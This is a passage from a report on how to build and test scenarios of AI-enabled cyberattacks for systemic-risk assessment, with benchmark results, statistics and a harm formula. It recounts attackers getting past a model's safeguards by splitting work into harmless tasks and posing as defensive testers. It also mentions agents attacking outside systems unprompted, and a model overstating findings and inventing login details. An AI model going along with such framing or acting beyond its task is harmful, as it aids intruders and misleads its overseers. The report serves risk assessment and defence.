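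Supplier attacks are therefore well documented, but the Swedish account mentions no role for AI. A scenario of this kind needs to specify what a model would add. The model might help a weaker group get into the supplier, or help an intruder find a way from the supplier's systems into its customers' systems. A model may have one of these abilities without the other.

### Critical infrastructure

Attacks on power, water or transport are systemic because so many people depend on these services. Murray and colleagues assign them to OC4 attackers, two levels above criminals who work with purchased passwords. In their scenarios, the intruder has to cross from the office network to the equipment that controls a physical process and then disrupt that process. They wrote one scenario for a small facility and one for a large one to see whether AI lets the same attacker take on better-defended targets.

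Recent attacks show that physical equipment is exposed. Infobae reports attacks in October and November 2026 on supermarket refrigeration in at least nine European countries, and similar attacks on blood banks in France and elsewhere. Its coverage does not mention AI either. The claim that a model would let a group cause a regional blackout is among the least supported in this field, because no public case shows the decisive step and ordinary computer tests do not include industrial equipment.

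### Espionage by states

Espionage accounted for 5.9% of the incidents ENISA recorded in 2025, or about 490 incidents. CursDeGuvernare's account of the agency's report describes espionage as a medium- and long-term strategic threat. Groups linked to Russia concentrated on public administration, defence and energy, and those linked to China on telecommunications, shipping, semiconductors and manufacturing. The systemic harm is a lasting loss of secrets across a whole sector. Euros and hours of outage measure this harm poorly, and it is easier to count the organisations compromised and the months of undetected access.

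The best-known documented case is a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The company reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The operators got past the model's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and posing as a security firm doing defensive testing. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign.

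Security researchers soon raised doubts. Anthropic had not published technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let others verify the account or search for the same intruders. The group had relied largely on freely available tools, and the researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers were not inventing anything new. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so the operators had to check its work.

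The case is reasonable evidence that people have used an agent for most stages of real intrusions. It is much weaker evidence of uplift, because the share of work the model did does not show what the group could have achieved without it. A state agency with skilled staff and conventional automation might have reached the same targets with more people.

### The financial system in the ESRB's analysis

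The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (July 2026) argues that such models are a systemic risk and presents three hypothetical scenarios.

The argument starts from the premise that models help attackers more than defenders. Models make complex attacks cheaper, so defenders have to worry about more attackers. Banks can use models too, but they must test changes before installing them, wait for suppliers and keep old systems running. Small institutions are at the greatest disadvantage because some defensive costs, such as licences and staff, do not shrink with the size of the firm.

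AI models can also leave defenders less time to respond. A researcher who finds a serious flaw often gives the software's maker up to 90 days to fix it before announcing it, and attackers have traditionally needed more time after that to build a working exploit. According to the ESRB, current models can reportedly shorten this process to much less than a day. A patch can also help attackers, since comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. A bank might therefore have to install a fix before an attacker can use it to build an exploit.

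Hurrying also carries risks. The ESRB gives the example of the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, which was caused by a faulty update to security software rather than an attacker. By some estimates, it cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

The ESRB distinguishes "systematic" pressure, in which attackers hit many institutions independently, from a "systemic" event, in which the combined damage impairs the financial system. Shared software and suppliers make systematic pressure more likely to become systemic, because the same flaw can disable many institutions at once. Repeated disruptions could also lead to a systemic event if customers lose confidence and move their money.

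| | Gradual erosion of trust | Strategic intelligence gathering | Coordinated disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Organised criminals and state-affiliated groups seeking profit | Highly capable states and their intelligence services | Second-tier cyber powers and affiliated groups |
| Target | Small and medium-sized banks, non-bank lenders and investors, crypto firms | Large banks, central banks and supervisors | Payment, clearing and settlement systems, and the most important institutions |
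| Course | Separate thefts and ransomware attacks on weakly defended firms | Hidden access to most large banks and authorities within three months | Synchronised attack alongside a disinformation campaign |
| Harm | Crypto firms fail, one bank goes into resolution, deposits move to larger banks | Lost secrets put EU firms at a lasting competitive disadvantage | Severe short- and long-term damage to the EU financial sector |

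The disruption scenario has the most steps. A state obtains a working copy of an advanced model, and European intelligence services learn that the model will probably leak within months. The state uses the model to find flaws in financial infrastructure and establishes footholds there, while the intelligence services expect attacks on defence, energy and water. When the state can no longer hide its use of the model, it attacks early with whatever access it has, starts the disinformation campaign and leaks the model to criminals and activists, who add more attacks. Backup systems cannot handle so many failures at once.

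The ESRB offered the three scenarios as aids to discussion and attached no likelihood to any of them. They specify attackers, motives and targets, which many scenarios do not, but they are not ready for testing. The disruption scenario, for example, has no measure of harm, such as hours without payments, and specifies no test result that would count against it. It also combines several events that have little to do with a model's abilities, including an intelligence failure and a deliberate leak.

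The ESRB cites a British government test in which the latest models completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while models from late 2025 completed 34% of it on average. This is strong evidence of progress on a replica network, but the ESRB acknowledges that data on real-world use are limited. It also expects such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. In all three scenarios, EU institutions lack proper access to comparable models. Publishing a model's weights would give them access to that model, but would also give every attacker access.

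### An agent that acts without instruction

In this last family, an agent attacks a system without being asked to, in pursuit of some other goal. The template is the same except that, instead of an attacker, the scenario specifies who runs the agent, its task, its permissions and computing power, and how closely people watch it. The obstacle is whatever normally keeps the agent within bounds, such as a network restriction or a human approval step.

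Incidents with models under test, including the one in July 2026, show that agents can attack outside systems without being told to, but they do not show that such an attack would spread widely. It could become systemic if many copies of an agent had the same permissions and the same tendency to attack. To argue against this scenario, a developer would need evidence about the model's behaviour as well as its skill, unless the model is too weak to break out of any environment.

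### A scenario for the example company

The 60-person company with the open-weight model could start with a supplier attack, because the damage is well documented and the model's possible contribution is specific. The figures below for the attacker and the level of harm are illustrative.

| Part of the template | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker and resources | Three criminals who can rent ransomware and run existing tools but cannot write exploits; two months and €25,000 |
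| Target | IT service providers with municipal customers in several EU countries, all using the same remote-access software and taking over three months to install critical patches |
| Stage | Gaining first access to the providers |
| Obstacle removed | The group must currently buy an exploit or wait for one to circulate; with the model, it could make one while most providers are still unpatched |
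| Harm and unit | Municipality-days without administrative systems; serious from 1,000, for example 200 municipalities for five days |
| Evidence that would rule it out | On flaws disclosed after its training, the model with safeguards removed gives this group no meaningful advantage over the best open-weight model already available |

The figure of 200 municipalities comes from the Swedish attack. An attack on one supplier in one country might not have a significant impact on the EU market, so the scenario involves several providers with the same flaw.

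The last entry compares the model with an existing one because an absolute standard would be very hard to meet. Suppose the model fails on all 60 of the flaws in a test. By a standard approximation (3 divided by the number of attempts), its true success rate could still be as high as 5%. If the group could choose among 40 suitable flaws over a year, and success on each were independent, the group's chance of getting at least one working exploit would be up to 87%. Lowering that limit to below 10% would take about 1,100 failures in a row, and few small companies could assemble that many realistic test cases.

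Comparing the model with an existing open-weight model narrows the question to whether publication changes what the group can do. In a July 2026 action plan available from the Council of the EU, the European Commission notes that different models, including open ones, offer advanced cyber capabilities. With this approach, however, every model in a series could pass if each were only slightly better than the last.

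If the company had kept the model on its own servers, the attackers would have to get past its safeguards on every request, and the company could close their accounts. Open weights remove both obstacles and let the attackers train the model further for the task. The Code lists the release strategy and the removal of guardrails as sources of risk, so the company should test a version without safeguards and allow for some additional training.

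Computing costs would not stop the group. If the model has 220 billion parameters, as in the earlier calculation, and each takes one byte, the weights occupy 220 gigabytes and fit on four chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 per chip-hour, running the four chips continuously for 60 days costs about $11,500.

The company would also be unlikely to learn of the attack. Anthropic could describe its cases because the attackers used its servers, but nobody can observe the use of downloaded weights in the same way. The public record of AI-assisted attacks therefore probably understates the use of open models, and a lack of known cases is weak evidence that they are safe. Because the release is permanent, the scenario should allow for better tools that appear over the next year or two.

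Defenders could use the same weights to look for flaws in their own systems. This would help the providers in this scenario only a little, because they have not installed a fix that the software's maker has already published.

### Common faults

Many scenarios are too vague to test. For example, no test result could rule out "The model could help criminals attack hospitals", because almost any model could help a little with something. A developer can check a scenario by giving it to two testers separately and comparing the tests they propose. If one plans a quiz about malware and the other a simulated break-in, the scenario probably doesn't specify the stage of the attack or the obstacle the attacker faces.

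A developer may also describe only worst cases. If the example company's only scenario is a blackout across several countries, it can truthfully report that its model is nowhere near capable of causing one, but miss that the model makes extortion easier. Conversely, a frightening scenario can lead a developer to withhold a model that adds nothing to what attackers already have. Murray and colleagues' pairs of small and large targets are a good remedy because they show where along the range a model begins to matter.

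A scenario that leaves out the attacker can still sound precise, so the omission is easy to overlook. For example, "The model finds an unknown flaw in banking software" specifies a target and a stage of the attack, and a developer could readily test it. But that ability may save an intelligence service with a hundred specialists only a few days, while it may let a lone criminal carry out an attack that was previously impossible. The model's test score would be the same in both cases, so a developer that hasn't specified the attacker cannot tell which of these risks it has measured.

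## Testing what a model can do

The example company's scenario depends on the ability to turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit before most targets have installed the fix. Testers can assess such an ability with questions, hacking exercises, flaws in real software or attacks on a whole simulated network. More realistic tests are harder to build and usually give a developer fewer tasks and attempts to draw conclusions from.

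### Question sets

In the simplest tests, the model answers security questions, often multiple-choice, and a program checks its answers against a key. *PACEbench* (2025) lists WMDP, CyberMetric, SecEval and SecBench among the question sets. Other tests, such as RedCode and CyberSecEval, require the model to write attack code, which is closer to practical work.

A model can correctly describe every stage of an intrusion and still get stuck when a command returns an unexpected error, so a high score is weak evidence of danger. A very low score is more informative. Mougan and colleagues argue that a model that clearly fails simplified tasks is unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tester has to allow for guessing, though, because random answers score about 25% on questions with four options.

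### Capture-the-flag tasks

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions. The tasks cover six areas, including web security, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). For each task, the agent receives a short description, some files and often network access to a server that holds the flag. It works in an isolated copy of Kali Linux, an operating system with built-in security tools. The agent runs commands through its scaffold (the software around the model) until it submits a flag or runs out of steps. A program checks any flag it submits.

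The fastest human teams took between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours to solve these tasks. In 2024, the best models solved none that had taken those teams more than 11 minutes. To learn more from failures, Zhang and colleagues divided each task into subtasks, such as identifying the file that contains the error. A model that answers four of five subtask questions scores 0.8 instead of 0. But the questions also act as hints, so this score does not show what the model could do alone.

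Models' scores on cyber tasks have risen quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that success on its apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on capture-the-flag challenges between August and November 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

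AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. It exceeded 85% on apprentice-level tasks, but UC Today notes that several competing models scored about the same, so the easier tasks no longer separate the leading models. They could still be useful to a small developer whose model is well behind.

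### Finding and reproducing flaws in real software

The designer of a capture-the-flag task builds a puzzle with a solution in mind. Three other tests use real programs and differ mainly in how much help the model gets.

*HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024) tests models on a copy of the web server Nginx in which the organisers of a US defence research competition had planted 14 flaws. For each flaw, the model receives the file that contains it, the code that will pass the model's input to the server, and the type of error to cause, and must write an input that causes that error. A sanitizer, a tool that stops a program and reports when it misuses memory, checks the result. The model has up to 15 attempts, in three rounds of five, and within each round it can use feedback on what went wrong to revise its input.

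OpenAI's o1-preview solved 13 of the 14, and two models from early 2025 solved 10. A current leading model would probably solve nearly all of them. Success would still be weak evidence of risk, because a real attacker has to find the right file first. Failure with this much help would be better evidence that a model lacks the skill.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, set up 25 real systems with 40 flaws for which organisations had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. Each flaw gives rise to three tasks:

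- **Detect.** The agent receives the code and the running system but no description of the flaw. It has to write an attack that works on the current version and fails on a version in which someone has fixed a known flaw. Visible damage, such as deleted data, also counts.
- **Exploit.** The agent also receives a description of the flaw and has to produce a specified effect.
- **Patch.** The agent has to fix the flaw without breaking the rest of the system.

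The best BountyBench scores in 2025, with up to three attempts per task, were 12.5% for detection, 67.5% for exploitation and 90% for patching. OpenAI's Codex CLI agent with the o3 model exploited 47.5% of the flaws when given a description of each, but detected only 12.5% without one. A developer's report of "success on BountyBench" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the task.

The third test, *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), is much larger, with 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. The model receives a description of a flaw, with a median length of 24 words, and a codebase with a median of about 387,000 lines. It must write an input that triggers the flaw. A program runs this input on the versions before and after the fix, and the model succeeds only if the first crashes and the second does not. Wang and colleagues cite research in which experts took about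 five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report.

The best result in 2025 was 22%, by OpenAI's GPT-5 on a random subset of 300 tasks. The amount of help given to the model can vary here too. An agent with the older GPT-4.1 reproduced only 3.5% of the flaws without any description. In the setting with the most help, the model receives the fix. That setting is closest to the example company's scenario, because attackers can also study a published fix.

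CyberGym has two gaps for the company's purpose. It covers errors in memory use, mostly in C and C++ programs, and it tests whether a model can cause a crash, which is only the start of a working exploit. Newer tests address parts of the problem. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on models trained for security work, uses ExploitBench and Exploit-Gym to test full exploit development, and *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) covers the process from finding a flaw to repairing it.

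The skill that CyberGym measures carries over to real software. Wang and colleagues' agents found 34 previously unknown flaws in open-source projects. This is stronger evidence than a score on old flaws, because the agents could not have found the answers written down anywhere.

### Attacks on a simulated network

Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out an attack that takes many steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps in nine milestones, including reconnaissance, stealing credentials and moving between machines. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Testers count the completed steps, so even a failed run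 shows how far the agent got.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April 2026 and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

The later version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes this range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version failed because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its attempts did not test its skill with industrial equipment.

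The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that by July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which put it roughly seven months behind the leaders. On AISI's 70 shorter tasks, the gap was about four months. The example company has to compare its model with the best open-weight model available, and open-weight models are improving quickly.

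AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with separate corporate, management and research areas and automatic protection on its machines. The designers did not deliberately include a route through it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The fastest run took five hours, the figure in Engadget's headline. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

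The result is strong evidence that these models can do original work over many hours, because there was no prepared solution to find. It is weaker evidence that they can break into a well-protected company from outside. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, and the testers had switched off one of Windows's main protections because it did not work well in the simulation.

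*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the model-testing company Irregular, is more reassuring about one of the two models, which had no success against "fully hardened targets". The two findings may be compatible, because testers have no common standard for what counts as hardened. A developer that calls a target hardened in a report should therefore list the defences that were running.

### The cyber time horizon

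AISI also combines its results on shorter tasks into a time horizon like METR's, but for cyber tasks and mainly at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. With up to 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI would expect it to succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

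To measure progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models over time:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t the number of months since then and d the doubling time. In November 2025, AISI estimated d at eight months, which means that the horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. Leaving out any single model moved the second estimate only between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

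Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. But within eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six.

It is unclear whether this is a new trend or a single jump. The set has only those six long tasks, few of them were timed with several people, and none is longer than 12 hours, so it cannot show how far the newest models have advanced beyond it. AISI also keeps the token budget low because, without the limit, models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. The figure is useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but it understates what an attacker with a larger token budget could do.

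### Choosing the set-up

A test score measures a model in a particular set-up. The developer has to decide which version of the model to test, which scaffold to use, and how many tokens and attempts to allow.

The developer should test the version it plans to release, or one very close to it. AISI's two sets of results for Mythos Preview came from different versions of the model. The developer should also test a version with refusals reduced, because a model may well be able to do a task that it declines. Ristea and Mavroudis saw o1-preview refuse some tasks and later solve them. In BountyBench, Zhang and colleagues recorded refusals in 14.1% of cases with o3 in Codex CLI but 0.37% with the same model in their own scaffold, perhaps because their instructions presented the work as legitimate.

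If the tester counts refusals as failures, the score depends on how often the model refuses as well as on what it can do. The example company has the weights, so it can train a version that refuses less often for the test. It should still record refusals separately, so that readers can see how many remain.

The scaffold, the software around the model, makes a large difference to results, and none is best for everything. In BountyBench, o3 patched 90% of the flaws with Codex CLI, which has special tools for editing code, but only 35% with a simpler custom scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited more flaws with the simpler scaffold (67.5%) than with Claude Code (57.5%), although the two set-ups also differed in other ways. A developer that tries only one scaffold may mistake its weaknesses for the model's.

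Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 with four scaffolds and found similar success rates. Together, though, the four solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. The researchers take this as a sign that the scaffolds have complementary strengths. But part of the gain probably comes from making four attempts at each task instead of one, since a model that succeeds only occasionally will solve more tasks with more attempts.

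The token budget matters at least as much. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for its easier capture-the-flag tasks, 50 million for the harder ones and 100 million for its ranges. On one range, The Last Ones, models were still improving when they reached the limit. The reasoning setting also affects results. GPT-5 solved 7.7% of the CyberGym subset with minimal reasoning and 22% with high reasoning.

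A developer can check for this kind of weak elicitation by plotting success against the budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is a lower limit on what the model can do. The criminals in the company's scenario can run the model day and night for two months, so a one-hour test would be a poor measure of what they could achieve with it.

The number of attempts a model is allowed affects what its score means as well as how precise it is. HonestCyberEval counts a flaw as solved if one of up to 15 attempts works, BountyBench allows three attempts, and AISI reports the share of individual runs that succeed. A model with an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt solves a task 10% of the time with one attempt, 27% with three and 79% with 15. The most suitable rule depends on the scenario, because an attacker who can retry unnoticed needs only one success,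 while an attacker who would be exposed by a failed attempt may not get another.

Finally, somebody has to read the transcripts, the records of what the model did. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini scored low partly because it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, and no user was there to answer. A different instruction might have changed that behaviour. Transcripts also show near misses. In HonestCyberEval, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the right weakness in one task but never made its input long enough to trigger it. An attacker with some skill could have corrected this, so counting the attempt as a plain failure would understate the risk.

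### What the Code asks of a test

Appendix 3 of the Code of Practice requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is true in the test setting and not a product of faulty methods. External validity means the result is a good guide to what the model would do outside the test. Reproducibility means someone else can get consistent results with the same materials and methods.

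The Code also requires elicitation to match at least what the attackers in the scenario could manage. A developer therefore has to consider those attackers' resources when setting the budget and scaffold.

To make its tests reproducible, the company would mainly need to record the exact versions of the model, scaffold and tasks, the instructions, the token and time limits, every attempt including the failed ones, and the rules for excluding a run. AISI excluded one GPT-6 Astra run that an unrelated infrastructure fault had interrupted, which seems reasonable, but a tester who decides on exclusions after seeing the scores could easily remove inconvenient results.

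Scores from different developers are often hard to compare because they use different set-ups. *Feyospace-v1* tests all the open-weight models on CyberGym in one scaffold but uses developers' own figures for the closed models. A gap of a few points between the two groups could come entirely from differences in scaffold or budget.

### What ten attempts can show

A result of 3 successes in 10 attempts is an observed rate of 30%, but the true rate could be very different. An exact 95% interval consists of the rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Its lower limit L is the rate at which three or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its upper limit U the rate at which three or fewer would:

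P(X ≥ 3 | L) = 0.025 and P(X ≤ 3 | U) = 0.025

where X is the number of successes in 10 independent attempts. Solving these gives an interval from about 7% to 65%. The same calculation for the other completed ranges gives:

| Range | Model | Successes | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
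| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 successes is weak evidence of improvement on its own, because if both versions had the same true success rate, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time. AISI's conclusion that the later version was stronger is more convincing because that version also completed Cooling Tower. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the Zero Energy results, since a model that usually fails would almost never succeed 12 times in a row.

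Failures need the same treatment. The approximation used earlier for the company's 60 flaws (3 divided by the number of attempts) gives a slightly high limit when there are few attempts. The exact one-sided 95% limit follows from setting the probability of n failures to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 20 attempts, the upper 95% confidence limit on its success rate is 13.9%. The developer therefore can't rule out that the model succeeds about once in seven attempts, which would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Bringing the limit below 1% takes 299 consecutive failures, and few developers will make that many attempts on a range where each run lasts 15 hours.

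These limits apply to repeated attempts at one task, and more attempts do not make up for having too few tasks. Suppose a model always solves 20 of 40 tasks and never solves the other 20. Ten attempts at each task produce 400 results, and treating them as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The correct figure is 7.9 points, because the repeats add no information and the sample is still 40 tasks. AISI accounts for this in its time-horizon estimates by repeatedly resampling both tasks and runs, which shows how much the estimate depends on each.

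More tasks also make it easier to compare two models, as the example company must. If its model and the best existing open-weight model each solve about 20% of the 300-task CyberGym subset, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 6.4 percentage points. With all 1,507 tasks, the margin is about 2.9 points. Giving both models the same tasks will usually narrow the margin further. If the company has decided that a five-point advantage would matter, the subset alone is probably too small to rule one out.

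However, sampling error is often a smaller problem than a poor set-up. GPT-5's score of 22% on the subset has a standard error of about 2.4 points, while the change in reasoning effort moved the score by more than 14 points. A score from a poor set-up can therefore be wrong by much more than its margin of error.

### Seen tasks, shortcuts and broken tests

A model may have seen a task or its solution in training, in which case a good score partly measures memory. Evaluators usually check for this by comparing the model's success rates on tasks from before and after its training cutoff. Wang and colleagues did this for four models and found no significant difference. GPT-4.1, for example, succeeded on 9.7% of older flaws and 5.6% of newer ones.

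The second figure comes from 8 successes in 142 tasks, so the true rate on new flaws could be between about 2% and 11%. The comparison makes a very large effect unlikely but can't rule out a moderate one. The check also becomes less useful over time. All of CyberGym's original flaws were public by April 2025, and the solutions to HonestCyberEval's tasks are public too. A model trained in 2026 may have seen all of them, which is why the example company's scenario requires newer flaws.

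Shortcuts also let a model score well without the skill the test is meant to measure. An agent with internet access might find a published solution, which is one reason to switch the connection off, as AISI did for Zero Energy. The setup error in that range gave the models a different shortcut, letting them reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

Automatic checks can catch some shortcuts. In CyberGym, agents produced 759 inputs that still crashed the program after the target bug was fixed, which meant they had triggered a different error. A check that accepted any crash would have counted these inputs as successes. To catch other shortcuts, the tester has to compare the route in the transcript with the one the scenario requires.

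Tests can also be broken. Zhang and colleagues mention capture-the-flag tasks that were impossible to solve. When every model fails a task, the task may be difficult or broken, and the score is zero either way. Cybench therefore includes a working solution for each task, and a program runs it to confirm that the task can be solved. A small developer that writes its own tasks should do the same before it treats a model's failure as reassuring.

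### Tests that are too easy, and networks that nobody defends

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure improvement. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in both network attack simulation and vulnerability research, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 94% and 85%. The new model is better by at least 6 and 15 percentage points, but the true difference could be far larger.

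A test can also be too hard to show any change. If the example company's model failed Zero Energy, the company would learn only that its model is weaker than the leading models of late 2026. An easier test, on which its model and the existing open-weight model each solve some tasks and fail others, would show more about how the two differ.

The lack of defenders is harder to correct. In The Last Ones, nobody watches the network, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

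Irregular's results suggest that leaving defenders out of a test range matters. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate for evasion rose only from 51% to 52%, while the scores for attack skills rose to the maximum. If models are improving faster at breaking in than at staying hidden, a range without defenders will overstate their progress against organisations that watch their networks. It may still be a fair test of attacks on the many organisations that do not watch their networks closely.

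*AgentCyberRange* (2026) added defences on individual machines and found that models could adapt their attacks to them. It leaves out phishing, attacks on Windows domains, cloud accounts and attacks through suppliers. A tester without a security team to play the defender can at least switch on monitoring and note when each run first raises a serious alarm. The number of runs that reach the goal before that point gives a rough estimate of how the model would do against a target that responds. This estimate depends on how quickly the defenders are assumed to react. The IT providers in the company's scenario might take days to react, or never do so.

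## Turning test results into an estimate of risk

A test score leaves out much of what determines harm, including how many people attack, how often they try, how well their targets defend themselves and what a break-in costs the victim. The Code of Practice requires an estimate of probability and severity, so a developer has to find numbers for all of these.

### The harm formula

For a single harm scenario, the expected yearly harm is

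H = N × A × p × D

where N is the number of attackers, A the number of attempts each makes in a year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds and D the average damage per success. The developer calculates H once for attackers without the model and once for attackers who have it. The difference is the harm due to uplift. D can be in euros or any other unit, such as the municipality-days in the company's scenario.

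In an invented example, 200 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes €500,000 of damage. This comes to 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and €10 million of damage a year. With the model, each group makes eight attempts a year and 3% of them succeed. This comes to 1,600 attempts, 48 successes and €24 million of damage, so uplift adds €14 million a year.

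The answer changes a good deal if the 3% is slightly wrong:

| Success rate with the model | Successes a year | Yearly harm | Harm due to uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 40 | €20 million | €10 million |
| 3% | 48 | €24 million | €14 million |
| 4% | 64 | €32 million | €22 million |

Measuring a rate of 3% with a standard error of a quarter of a percentage point would take about 4,700 attempts, and the result would still apply only to the test, not to real targets. A developer that reports only the €14 million therefore claims more precision than it has.

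Because the terms multiply, the two increases together add more than the sum of their separate effects. In the example, more attempts alone would add €6 million and a higher success rate alone would add €5 million, but together they add €14 million. Murray and colleagues, whose cyber models use the same four terms, use logarithms to divide the combined increase between its causes. Here the total grows by a factor of 2.4, which is 1.6 (more attempts) times 1.5 (higher success rate). On a logarithmic scale, the extra attempts account for 54% of the increase and the higher success rate for 46%.

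The formula works badly for attacks that do not yet happen. If hobbyists cannot attack a power plant today, N and A are both zero, and multiplying them by any factor still gives zero. The developer then has to guess absolute numbers without a precedent. This is a problem because lower barriers to entry are one of the two ways the Code expects models to cause harm.

### Splitting an attack into stages

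Few people publish figures on failed attacks, so a single value for p is hard to justify. Murray and colleagues estimate it stage by stage instead. Their fullest example is a ransomware group of about ten people that enters small and medium-sized companies through flaws in internet-facing software, which is close to the example company's scenario. These are their estimates for the group without AI:

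| Stage | Most likely chance of success | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining first access | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running its own code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Obtaining higher permissions | 70% | 25–90% |
| Exploring the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keeping control of the intrusion | 90% | 80–100% |
| Getting the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
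| Disrupting the victim's systems | 80% | 60–90% |
| Getting the victim to pay | 30% | 15–50% |

Each figure is the chance that a stage succeeds if the previous one did, so the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of all ten. The most likely values give about 6% for the nine technical stages and about 2% for an attack that ends in a payment.

Suppose a model raises the chance of first access from 60% to 90% and changes nothing else. The chance that the whole attack succeeds then rises by half, from about 2% to about 3%. A model that makes data collection certain to succeed raises the overall chance by only a ninth, because that stage already succeeds 90% of the time. Murray and colleagues therefore did not ask their experts about AI's effect on stages that already succeed at least 85% of the time.

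The method treats every stage as either a success or a failure. In a real attack, an intruder may get in but leave traces that help defenders later. The calculation could therefore overstate the usefulness of a model that speeds up the first stage but leaves more traces.

### Counting attackers and attempts

To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 criminal affiliates who rent ransomware from larger operators. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of the right size. They then kept the share that targets companies of this size (40%), the share that both steals and encrypts data (40%) and the share that gets in through software flaws (29%). This left about 10 groups, with a range of 1 to 40.

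They estimated about 150 attempts a year from the hours a ten-person team can work, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from the regular income a team needs to stay together. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

The second and third of these estimates both assume that about 10% of attempts succeed technically, so the figures for attempts and success rates are not independent evidence. If the true rate were 5%, the same record of successful attacks would imply twice as many attempts. This error partly cancels out in the baseline, which multiplies attempts by the success rate. The estimate of the number of groups is not constrained in this way, and the top of its range is 40 times the bottom.

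### From a test score to the four terms

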